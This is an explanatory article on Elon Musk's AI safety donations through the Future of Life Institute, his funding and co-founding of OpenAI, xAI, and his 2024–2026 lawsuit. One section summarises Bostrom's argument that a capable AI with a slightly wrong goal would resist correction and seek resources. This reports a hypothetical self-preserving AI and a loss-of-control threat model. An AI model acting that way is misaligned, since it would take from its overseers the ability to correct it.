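# Elon Musk as AI safety donor, OpenAI co-founder and owner of xAI

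## The people, the organisations and the legal terms

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. In 2015 he gave $10 million for research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety is research and practice meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. Later that year he co-founded OpenAI, the laboratory that went on to make ChatGPT, and gave it tens of millions of dollars in its first years. He left its board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit purpose, but a jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late.

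Musk has funded AI safety research, backed OpenAI and now owns its competitor xAI, and the trial of his suit against OpenAI raised the question of how these roles affect one another. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Musk warned the jury of AI "killing us all" and said the only safeguard was to keep it out of the control of anyone with a profit motive. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reported that OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury Musk had lost a power struggle and was nursing his "sour grapes". Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a defendant in the suit, calling Musk "a jerk" who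 nonetheless "does really care" about humanity's future. Savitt and Altman could both be right, because Musk could fear AI and also want to be the one who builds it. A verdict on his sincerity would therefore not settle what his money and his companies did.

### Musk in 2014

Musk came to AI as an investor, not a researcher. Isaacson traces Musk's interest to a conference in 2012, where he met Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, a British company that wanted to build computers that could learn to think like humans. Musk told Hassabis that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk decided that Hassabis might be right and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

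He also invested in Vicarious, another AI company. When CNBC asked him about these holdings on June 17, 2014, he denied wanting a return on them and said, "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on" (Weiss, *Elon Musk*, 2014). In remarks to CNBC that year, he mentioned the *Terminator* films and "some scary outcomes", and said people should try to make sure the outcomes were good (Fortune, 2017).

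That August he took the warning to Twitter. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces two posts dated August 3. In one, Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In the other, he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but said it was increasingly probable that they were. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) By October he wanted governments to begin regulating AI development. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* quotes him as saying that HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible.

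### Why some researchers feared losing control

Musk's posts give no argument, but the book he recommended does. Raw Story (2014) summarised it as the claim that humans will soon no longer be the most intelligent "animal" on the planet. That alone would not be alarming, and Bostrom's case needs several more steps. Nothing suggests that the human brain marks an upper limit on intelligence, and a machine good enough at programming could work on its own code, so once it surpassed humans its lead might grow quickly. Greater intelligence would not give it human values, because a system can pursue almost any goal competently. People are also bad at specifying exactly what they want, so the system's goal may differ from the one its builders intended. For nearly any goal, it helps to stay switched on and to have more resources. A sufficiently capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore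 have reason to resist correction, and its builders might discover the error only when they could no longer correct it.

The *Terminator* comparison is misleading because this story doesn't require anyone to build a malicious machine. If the story is right, the danger is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many AI researchers in 2014 thought such systems were too remote to plan for, and each step in the story is open to dispute, especially the speed of self-improvement. Musk's later version is closer to Bostrom's than to Hollywood's. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in his testimony he compared advanced AI to a "very smart child" whom nobody can control once it grows up, but in whom one can instil honesty and integrity beforehand. The comparison assumes that builders know how to instil values in a machine,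 which is the problem safety researchers were trying to solve.

### DeepMind, Google and the quarrel with Larry Page

Musk also worried about who would own the technology. He and Larry Page, co-founder of Google, had been friends for more than a decade, and Musk often slept at Page's house in Palo Alto, where he brought up the dangers of AI late at night. In Isaacson's account, the two argued in front of guests at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk said that without safeguards machines might replace humans. Page asked why that would matter if the machines were more intelligent, or even conscious, and said it would be the next stage of evolution. He accused Musk of bias in favour of his own species, and Musk agreed that he was "pro-human". Page disputed that the outcome would be bad, not that it might happen, and technical safeguards could not resolve that disagreement.

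At the end of 2013 Musk heard that Google meant to buy DeepMind. He and a friend, the investor Luke Nosek, tried to raise money for a rival offer and spent an hour on Skype with Hassabis. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him. Google announced the purchase in January 2014. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) gives the price as $500 million. Musk's $5 million investment in DeepMind had let him follow the company's work but gave him no power to stop the sale. Larry Page agreed to set up a safety council with Musk as a member. It met once, at SpaceX, and Musk came away thinking it was worthless.

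The date of the quarrel is uncertain. Musk testified in 2026 that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'", and Roytburg reports that Musk placed the conversation in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* notes that Isaacson's date of 2013 differs from other accounts. The two men may well have had the argument more than once. But Musk was warning about AI on television in June 2014 and had tried to keep DeepMind from Google before that, so his concern cannot have begun with a conversation in 2015. As a plaintiff, he also had a reason to present OpenAI as founded out of concern for safety.

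Musk's fear of concentration is better documented. He told the court that in 2015 Google had all the money, all the computers and all the talent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In a 2023 interview that Thier quotes, he put DeepMind's share of AI talent at about three-quarters. Both figures are rhetorical, but they explain the form of his response. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* records that he asked in court what the opposite of Google would be and answered, "An open-source nonprofit."

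### The organisations and their founders

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others founded it in 2014. FLI distributed Musk's $10 million as research grants.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Musk wanted "a Linux version of AI", as he put it in Isaacson's extract, referring to the free operating system that no single company controls. OpenAI has since become a frontier laboratory, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. It keeps its most capable models closed.

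xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, makes the chatbot Grok and competes with OpenAI directly. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, on terms that made the two companies together worth roughly $1.25 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Drops Apple From AI Antitrust Suit, Keeps Aiming At OpenAI*. SpaceX has since renamed it twice. Cybernews' *Musk renames SpaceXAI following Trump's “super intelligence” demand* dates the first new name, SpaceXAI, to the February purchase, while RB.RU's *Илон Маск ликвидировал xAI*, a Russian business report, puts it after SpaceX listed its shares in June. The second came in October 2026, when President Trump wanted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and Musk, as Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported, announced that the unit would become SpaceXSI. Most of its history took place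 under the name xAI.

Musk sued both Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator when he and Musk planned OpenAI, and he later became OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, citing a lack of confidence in him, and took him back five days later. Brockman, a software engineer who had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, co-founded OpenAI and is its president.

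Ilya Sutskever was one of Google's leading AI scientists until OpenAI hired him in 2015 as co-founder and chief scientist, with a salary of $1.9 million. Musk recruited him personally. Thier quotes Musk telling his biographer that Page felt betrayed and "refused to hang out with me anymore". Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started his own laboratory, Safe Superintelligence.

### The legal terms

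A nonprofit is an organisation without owners. It may charge for its work, run a surplus and hold shares in companies, but it may not pay that surplus out to its founders, directors or donors. Someone who gives a nonprofit $10 million therefore receives no shares and no vote. A donor can gain influence only through a seat on the board, conditions attached to the gift, or the organisation's need for further donations.

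A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor pays money into it, can take a tax deduction at once, and recommends grants to other charities. The sponsor legally owns the money once it is paid in, and makes the grants. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that Musk gave OpenAI $38 million through an intermediary. When a gift is indirect, people can dispute whose gift it was and whose conditions, if any, applied to it.

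Those conditions matter because of the charitable trust, an arrangement that requires whoever holds the property to use it for a stated charitable purpose. A court can infer a trust from what the giver and the recipient said and did, even if they never signed a document that uses the word "trust". State attorneys general do most of the enforcement, and donors can sue only in narrower circumstances. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* explains that Musk claimed his donations had created such a trust and that OpenAI's leaders had breached it. He also claimed unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else.

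A nonprofit cannot sell shares, so it struggles to raise billions of dollars. In 2019, OpenAI addressed this by creating a capped-profit company, a subsidiary that took investors' money and limited their returns, at first to 100 times what they put in, while the nonprofit kept control. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The cap was a term in OpenAI's own agreements, not a feature of company law, so a later agreement could remove it.

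A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company, formed under American state law, with no limit on returns. Its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The law largely lets the directors decide how to balance the two, so it matters a great deal who appoints them. In the restructuring of October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit took a 26% stake and the right to appoint and remove all the directors, which gives it formal control. However, Local News Matters points out that the two boards are identical except for one person, and considers it only theoretically possible that the nonprofit's board would overrule the company's.

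A statute of limitations sets the deadline for bringing a claim. The period usually starts when the harm occurs, or when the claimant knew or should have known of it. Musk filed his federal suit in August 2024, so under a three-year limit he could not sue over a harm he already knew of by August 2021. IBTimes Australia gives that cut-off for the first of his three claims at trial, and August 2022 and November 2021 for the other two. A defendant can win on this ground without showing that the conduct was lawful.

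In American federal courts, juries decide most suits for damages, while judges decide claims in equity, the branch of law that covers trusts and the return of wrongful gains. A judge hearing an equitable claim may still seat an advisory jury, but its verdict isn't binding. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language analysis of the case, explains that Musk's claims were mainly equitable. The nine jurors' finding that he had sued too late therefore took effect only when Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it.

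### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google announces its purchase of DeepMind |
| August 2014 | Musk calls AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" |
| January 2015 | Musk announces his $10 million gift to FLI |
| December 2015 | Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit |
| August–September 2017 | Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever negotiate over OpenAI's future structure and fail to agree |
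| February 2018 | Musk leaves OpenAI's board |
| 2019 | OpenAI creates its capped-profit company; Microsoft invests $1 billion |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | Musk founds xAI |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman and reinstates him five days later |
| February 2024 | Musk sues OpenAI in a California state court |
| August 2024 | Musk files a new suit in federal court |
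| 2025 | A group of investors under Musk bids about $97 billion for the OpenAI nonprofit's assets, without success |
| April 2025 | OpenAI countersues Musk |
| October 2025 | OpenAI completes the restructuring |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI |
| April 27, 2026 | The trial of Musk's suit opens in Oakland, California |
| May 18, 2026 | The advisory jury finds that Musk sued too late |
| May 20, 2026 | The judge issues her order adopting the verdict |
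| June 2026 | SpaceX lists its shares on the stock market |
| July 2026 | The judge appoints a mediator for the claims still open between the two sides |
| September 2026 | X Corp and xAI drop Apple from a separate antitrust suit and keep their claims against OpenAI |
| October 2026 | Musk renames SpaceX's AI unit SpaceXSI |

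## The $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute

### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in early January 2015. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people came for three days of talks, and Jaan Tallinn paid for the whole event. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Tallinn had also co-founded, helped organise it. Musk attended, and CSER (2015) described him as one of its advisers.

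The conference led to an open letter and a longer paper on research priorities. The letter argued that AI had become successful enough for researchers to ask how to make it robust and beneficial as well as capable, and that they could start at once. Even researchers who expected no superintelligence for centuries could sign it. The signatories included research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and the founders of DeepMind. By the end of the year the letter had more than 8,600 signatures.

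Musk announced his gift on January 15. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in a statement in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), adding that he agreed with them. Kumar (2015) wrote in FLI's press release on the eventual awards, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, that this agreement among researchers had moved Musk to give. Musk had already been warning about AI in public for seven months when he announced the gift, so the letter cannot have caused his concern. He probably learned from it that respected researchers would do the work if somebody paid for it.

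### How FLI chose the projects

FLI published its call for proposals on January 22, a week after the pledge. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) described the competition as the first wave of the $10 million programme and put its value at about $6 million. FLI expected later competitions to focus on whatever had worked best. Researchers at universities and other nonprofits could apply for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for projects of up to three years. Teams that wanted to set up an AI policy research centre could request up to $1.5 million.

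Proposals had to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable, and FLI rated them by their expected benefit per dollar. It suggested topics in law, economics and education, but expected to spend about half the money on computer science. Its suggestions included verification, which means proving that a system meets its formal specification, and validity, the question of whether a system that meets its specification might still do things nobody wants. Validity put Bostrom's worry about badly specified goals in a form that computer scientists could begin to study with existing methods.

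The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to pay for work that government agencies and companies would not. It also expected some applicants to relabel research they were already doing. FLI warned in its answers to applicants, in *An International Request for Proposals*, that it would not fund such proposals or renew any it had funded by mistake.

Applicants sent a short summary by March 1, and a panel invited the best applicants to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages by May 17. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and a panel ranked them in late June. About 300 researchers and groups applied, requesting a total of $105 million. FLI announced 37 winners on July 1, about one in eight applicants, and the awards came to about 7% of the money requested.

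Musk had no vote in this procedure. The grants went through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large charity that manages such accounts. FLI, not Musk, advised the fund on what to pay. It collected the applications and had them reviewed, and the fund paid the researchers' institutions. FLI kept most reviewers' names secret, which makes informal influence by Musk hard to rule out, but the published accounts of the selection mention no role for him.

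### Open Philanthropy's share

The competition's second funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had followed the competition from the start because it regarded the grants as the first explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. It feared that strong applicants might lose interest in the subject if they received no funding.

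Howie Lempel, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser there and now the head of the AI laboratory Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. After its representatives attended the panel's meeting in June, Open Philanthropy settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had put in its strongest group.

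It also wanted to work around a condition on Musk's money. His contribution to the round was limited to $6 million, which FLI had to spend at $2 million a year for three years. Suppose a quarter of the first year's $2 million went to projects lasting only one year. Then $500,000 would go unused in each of the next two years, and FLI would award $5 million instead of $6 million. Open Philanthropy's money carried no such condition and could pay for the shorter projects. Lempel also helped rework other budgets to run over three years.

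The available evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy had more influence over individual awards than Musk did, although it supplied only about a sixth of the money. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that Amodei joined the review panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second stage. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy's staff believed that none of the ten would have advanced without him, though they weren't certain.

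They also had some complaints about FLI. FLI had estimated for them how many first-round proposals were of high quality, but when they read the proposals they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. FLI was trying to raise money from Open Philanthropy while advising it, so it had a reason to make the field look strong. The organisers also knew many of the applicants. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), a fuller version of the grant write-up, disclosed that Daniel Dewey, who did much of the work of running the competition, was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which shared the largest award.

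### What the grants paid for

The largest award was $1.5 million for a joint centre of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed, and CSER in Cambridge. Oxford University said in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that the money would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI. Musk had recommended Bostrom's book to his Twitter followers and was an adviser to CSER, so the award would look like patronage if he had picked the winners himself. It more likely went to these institutes because few groups were working on long-term AI policy, and Musk, Tallinn and the organisers already knew them. Researchers from both institutes later led a widely cited 2018 report on how criminals and governments might misuse AI. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

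Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, received $342,727, the largest grant for a single project. He explained in his summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* that he wanted AI systems to work out what people value by watching what they do. But people often fail to get what they want. A machine that inferred values from results alone might conclude, for example, that people don't mind cancer, because nobody has cured it. In 2016 Russell and three Berkeley colleagues published a method called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It treats a person and a robot as players in a game who both score by satisfying the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The robot therefore has a reason to watch and learn before it acts. The method is directly relevant to the fear that a capable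 machine would resist correction, but it is a mathematical model, not a safeguard that anyone could install. The institute was one of several funders of the work.

Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to study autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. Governments had begun to say that such weapons must stay under "meaningful human control", but hadn't agreed what the phrase meant. Roff proposed to define it and to build a public database of weapons that already had some autonomous functions. In April 2016 she and Richard Moyes, of the British campaign group Article 36, presented a paper on the definition to a United Nations meeting in Geneva. The study also appealed to the press. The Oxford Martin School's news story *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* listed it ahead of the Oxford and Cambridge centre, which had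 received eleven times as much. In the same story Max Tegmark, FLI's president, complained that the *Terminator* scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the main professional bodies in AI. His $200,000 project dealt with what he called "unknown unknowns", situations that a system's designers had not anticipated. He planned algorithms that would notice when the world had changed unexpectedly, rule out unsafe actions first, and ask people for help. A self-driving car that met something unlike its training data could then slow down instead of acting on a confident but unfounded guess.

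One of the smaller grants, $49,310, went to Katja Grace for AI Impacts, a project that collected evidence on when human-level AI might arrive. Grace (2015) calculated in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and a smaller grant from Bostrom's institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. During that year, she and colleagues surveyed several hundred machine-learning researchers about when machines would outperform people. Journalists and policy researchers cited the results for years, so the grant looks like one of the better-value ones in the round. But the survey had other backers too, and it is generally hard to credit a piece of research to one small grant.

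### How much of the $10 million reached researchers

The published totals differ. FLI's headline figure of $11 million was Musk's whole pledge plus Open Philanthropy's grant, and it included about $4 million that FLI had not yet awarded. The press release put the awards at about $7 million and the annual report at $7.1 million, but the 37 sums listed in the annual report add up to about $6.7 million. FLI's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. Some of the gap may reflect changes made after grants were recommended but before they were paid. Subtracting Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 from each of the award totals puts Musk's share of the first round between $5.3 million and $5.9 million.

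| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Musk's pledge, January 2015 | $10 million |
| Limit on Musk's money in the first round | $6 million over three years |
| Open Philanthropy's addition | $1.186 million |
| First-round awards, July 2015 | $6.5–7.1 million |
| Research grants paid by the end of 2015 | about $2.6 million |
| Part of the pledge kept for later work | $4 million |

Payments began on September 1, 2015, and the Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) set August 31, 2018 as the end date for multi-year grants. The $2.6 million paid in 2015 was 89% of FLI's $2.9 million spending that year. It included money from both funders and went mostly on first instalments. Researchers with longer projects had to report each year, and a committee could then renew, cut or increase their funding. In its annual report, FLI thanks Musk for his donation but does not give the dates or amounts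 of his payments.

The remaining $4 million is harder to trace. In July 2015 FLI planned to spend it on whichever areas turned out to be most promising. Open Philanthropy later gave FLI another $100,000, mainly to organise a further competition for technical research, and in 2018 FLI awarded about $2 million to ten researchers. It is unclear how much of that came from the original pledge. Only a little over half of Musk's $10 million went to the 37 projects of 2015, which Open Philanthropy also helped fund.

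### What the gift changed

Very little money went into AI safety before 2015. Most of the work came from two groups, Bostrom's institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that received $250,000 in the first round. Together they spent roughly $1.75 million in 2014, so Musk's $2 million a year was more than their combined budgets. By 2016 the whole field was spending about $6.5 million, about a third of it from FLI's grants. About half of the growth since 2014 came from elsewhere, including new safety work at DeepMind and at OpenAI, which Musk was also funding. These figures are rough because companies did not publish what their safety teams cost.

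The larger claim is that the gift made AI safety respectable. Tegmark wrote in the annual report that FLI had "helped the beneficial AI movement go mainstream" in 2015. FLI had an interest in saying so, but the list of winners gives the claim some support. Besides Dietterich, it included Francesca Rossi, president of the organisation behind the other leading general AI conference, and Manuela Veloso, one of Dietterich's predecessors. With people like these working on the subject, a young academic could take it up more safely.

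The open letter came before Musk's donation and, by his own account, was the reason for it. The letter also had at least one effect of its own. In its 2017 assessment, Open Philanthropy reported that the US National Science Foundation had adopted language similar to FLI's in a call for research on intelligent systems. An official there had contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell argued for the wording. Open Philanthropy also thought a military research programme on explainable AI might be connected with the publicity, but had no evidence of a link.

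The money funded research, which took far more work than signing a letter. Applicants had to spend weeks on a full proposal and, if successful, up to three years on the research. By April 2017, according to FLI's own count, the programme had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. These counts don't show whether the papers were good or whether researchers would have written them without the grants.

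Open Philanthropy assessed the projects but cautioned that it had not studied them in depth. Its staff thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and that nine more looked promising and would probably not have happened without the competition. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and the staff thought these recipients would have been fairly likely to do similar work anyway. The staff had also become more worried about the relabelling that FLI had tried to forbid. On this evidence, perhaps a third of the projects were both valuable and dependent on the programme. That is a respectable result for the first competition in a new field, but much less than the total of 37 projects suggests.

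The grants were also small. Many three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this drove some strong applicants away. It may also help explain why the round funded relatively little work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks from data. That proved to be the most serious gap, because deep learning is the method behind ChatGPT and the other systems that now worry safety researchers most.

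Academic AI safety would probably have found a major funder by 2016 without Musk. Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority in March 2015, before FLI had chosen any projects. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported that in 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to launch a centre under Russell at Berkeley, with further support from FLI and the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. That grant was about as large as Musk's entire share of the first round. Musk's money brought the field's growth forward by about a year and spread it over more universities than Open Philanthropy would have reached alone.

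## What Musk gave OpenAI and on what terms

### The plan for a laboratory outside Google

On May 25, 2015, a few months after Musk announced his gift to FLI, Sam Altman emailed him a much more ambitious proposal. The email appears in *OpenAI email archives*, a collection on the forum LessWrong of messages made public through the lawsuit. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at his firm, Y Combinator, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

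FLI's grants paid for research that could make AI safer regardless of who built it. Altman's plan, by contrast, was based on the idea that the choice of developer mattered a great deal. Musk already believed this, and had tried to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind eighteen months earlier.

Altman sent Musk details on June 24. Seven to ten researchers would try to build the first general AI, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would govern the project. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide unclear cases. The researchers would get shares in Y Combinator rather than in their own work, so that they wouldn't profit from any particular use of it. Altman promised only "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source, or publish for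 anyone to use and modify. Musk replied, "Agree on all", according to *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field's list of trial exhibits for The Verge.

In October Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years. He also proposed that the two of them start a safety board, which would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk wanted to settle governance before he gave OpenAI any money. "This is critical," he wrote, adding that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. To guard against that, he sought seats on a board rather than attaching conditions to his gifts.

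Altman and Musk had still not settled the legal form in late November. Altman planned a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI, with himself, Musk and Ilya Sutskever as directors. Musk objected that it sounded like a subsidiary of Y Combinator, and that paying people partly in Y Combinator stock muddied their incentives. "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit," he wrote. A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders. OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in a blog post as evidence that Musk had questioned the nonprofit form from the beginning.

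But in another email that month, which Field also lists, Musk suggested an independent, "pure play 501c3", meaning a tax-exempt charity, whose purpose would be strong AI "distributed widely to humanity". Any surplus would go into its reserves. Musk seems to have been undecided about the form until shortly before the founding in December. He eventually chose a nonprofit, but it's hard to find any point in 2015 when he made his funding conditional on it.

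His reasons for taking part are clearer. He proposed the name "Freemind" because it suggested the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He told Altman that he would spend less time on SpaceX and Tesla if necessary, because if AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "action should follow belief". Musk wrote this more than eight years before he sued, when he had no case to win, so it is better evidence of his motives than what he said in court. His later account is consistent with it. In a 2023 tweet quoted in Fortune (2023), he called OpenAI an open-source nonprofit meant "to serve as a counterweight to Google".

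### Name, recruits and publicity

In the same tweet, Musk also claimed that he named OpenAI and chose "Open" because the software was to be open source. He repeated the claim under oath. He and Altman drafted the launch announcement together, and the published text stayed fairly close to Musk's version. He told Altman that the "whole point" of the announcement was to attract top talent. In his draft, he warned recruits that the pay would be low compared with what others offered, so the announcement had to persuade them that the cause and the people behind it were worth the difference. Musk's recruitment of Sutskever from Google probably mattered as much as the money he gave in the first year.

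Musk could also get OpenAI things that were hard to buy. In April 2016 he asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, to sell OpenAI an early unit of a new supercomputer. Musk assured him that OpenAI had no connection with Tesla and was "a non-profit funded by me and a few others". Huang promised OpenAI one of the first machines and delivered it in person.

Musk told the court that without him OpenAI "would not exist", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). That is plausible for 2015, when Altman had an idea but no laboratory. But OpenAI says it also helped Musk. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says that in early 2017 he had it send a team to help fix Tesla's self-driving software. The team included Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. Musk hired him for Tesla that June, and wrote that the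 people at OpenAI were "gonna want to kill me". OpenAI was Musk's opponent in court when it published this account, but Musk's email confirms the hire.

### The billion dollars

OpenAI announced in December 2015 that its donors had committed $1 billion. According to EncycloReader, which reproduces Wikipedia's text, the pledges came from Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel, and from Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research. In the announcement, OpenAI gave no schedule and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the sum in the next few years.

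In a blog post answering Musk's first suit, OpenAI (2024) said that Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and suggested $1 billion. The longer extract in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) includes his assurance, "This is real," and his promise to cover whatever the others didn't provide.

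OpenAI received about $133.2 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, according to its motion for summary judgment (OpenAI 2025), which asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. That is 13% of the announced sum. Musk gave about $38 million, or 29% of the donations. His share was far higher at first. Brockman's notes of a November 2017 meeting record Musk complaining that he hadn't expected to provide 70% of the cash, and that people whose names were on the website had paid nothing. If the 70% was right, the other donors together had given only about $12 million by then. They gave most of their money after Musk had stopped his main payments.

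*I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), an entry in The Verge's trial blog, records Musk's concession at trial that he had offered up to $1 billion. He explained that he had stopped paying because he lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders. Read literally, his email would have made him responsible for the missing $867 million. Nobody seems to have read it that way, and OpenAI did not sue him for the money. But the email weakens his case, because he wants the court to treat his co-founders' informal assurances from those years as binding. His best answer is that his commitment and theirs both depended on OpenAI remaining the kind of organisation he had agreed to fund.

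### Reconciling the figures

Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most reliable breakdown of Musk's payments, in an undisputed part of the record. He gave $5 million a quarter during 2016 and 2017 and paid $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's offices. Subtracting the rent from the $38 million total leaves about $25 million, which matches five quarterly payments. According to his deposition, he made the last of these in May 2017.

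| Support | Amount | Period | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly gifts of $5 million | about $25 million | 2016 to May 2017 | YC.org, then donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity |
| Office rent | $12.7 million | September 2016 to September 2020 | The same intermediaries |
| **Total in money** | **about $38 million** | **2016–2020** | |
| Four Tesla cars | value not established | 2017 | For four employees whom Musk named |
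| Reputation, time and recruiting | no agreed value | from 2015 | Direct |

OpenAI told Musk to give through its fiscal sponsor, YC.org, a charity linked to Y Combinator. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts for a project still waiting for its own tax-exempt status. Once OpenAI had that status, Musk switched to donor-advised funds at the investment companies Vanguard and Fidelity. Gonzalez Rogers noted that neither side had identified a case in which YC.org or a fund failed to pass his money on when asked.

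Other totals are still cited. In his 2024 complaints, Musk claimed to have given more than $44 million. OpenAI said that year that it had received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others. Both $38 million and $44 million fall below OpenAI's upper limit, but if Musk had given $44 million of the $133.2 million, the other donors would have given about $89 million, slightly less than OpenAI said. The lower figure therefore fits the accounts better, and Musk testified to $38 million "in strict monetary terms". The other $6 million remains unexplained. Musk told the jury he had paid full price for four cars, but they cannot account for that much.

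His earlier claims were much higher. In March 2023 he tweeted that he had donated about $100 million. That May he told CNBC that it was "some number on the order of $50 million". The Tribune's *Musk never donated 100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI* reported that the technology site TechCrunch could trace only $15 million to him. The figure is probably low because he gave through a donor-advised fund. Such a fund pools many donors' money and reports grants under its own name, so outsiders cannot tell who recommended a grant. For several years the public had to rely mostly on Musk's own exaggerated claims about the size of his gifts.

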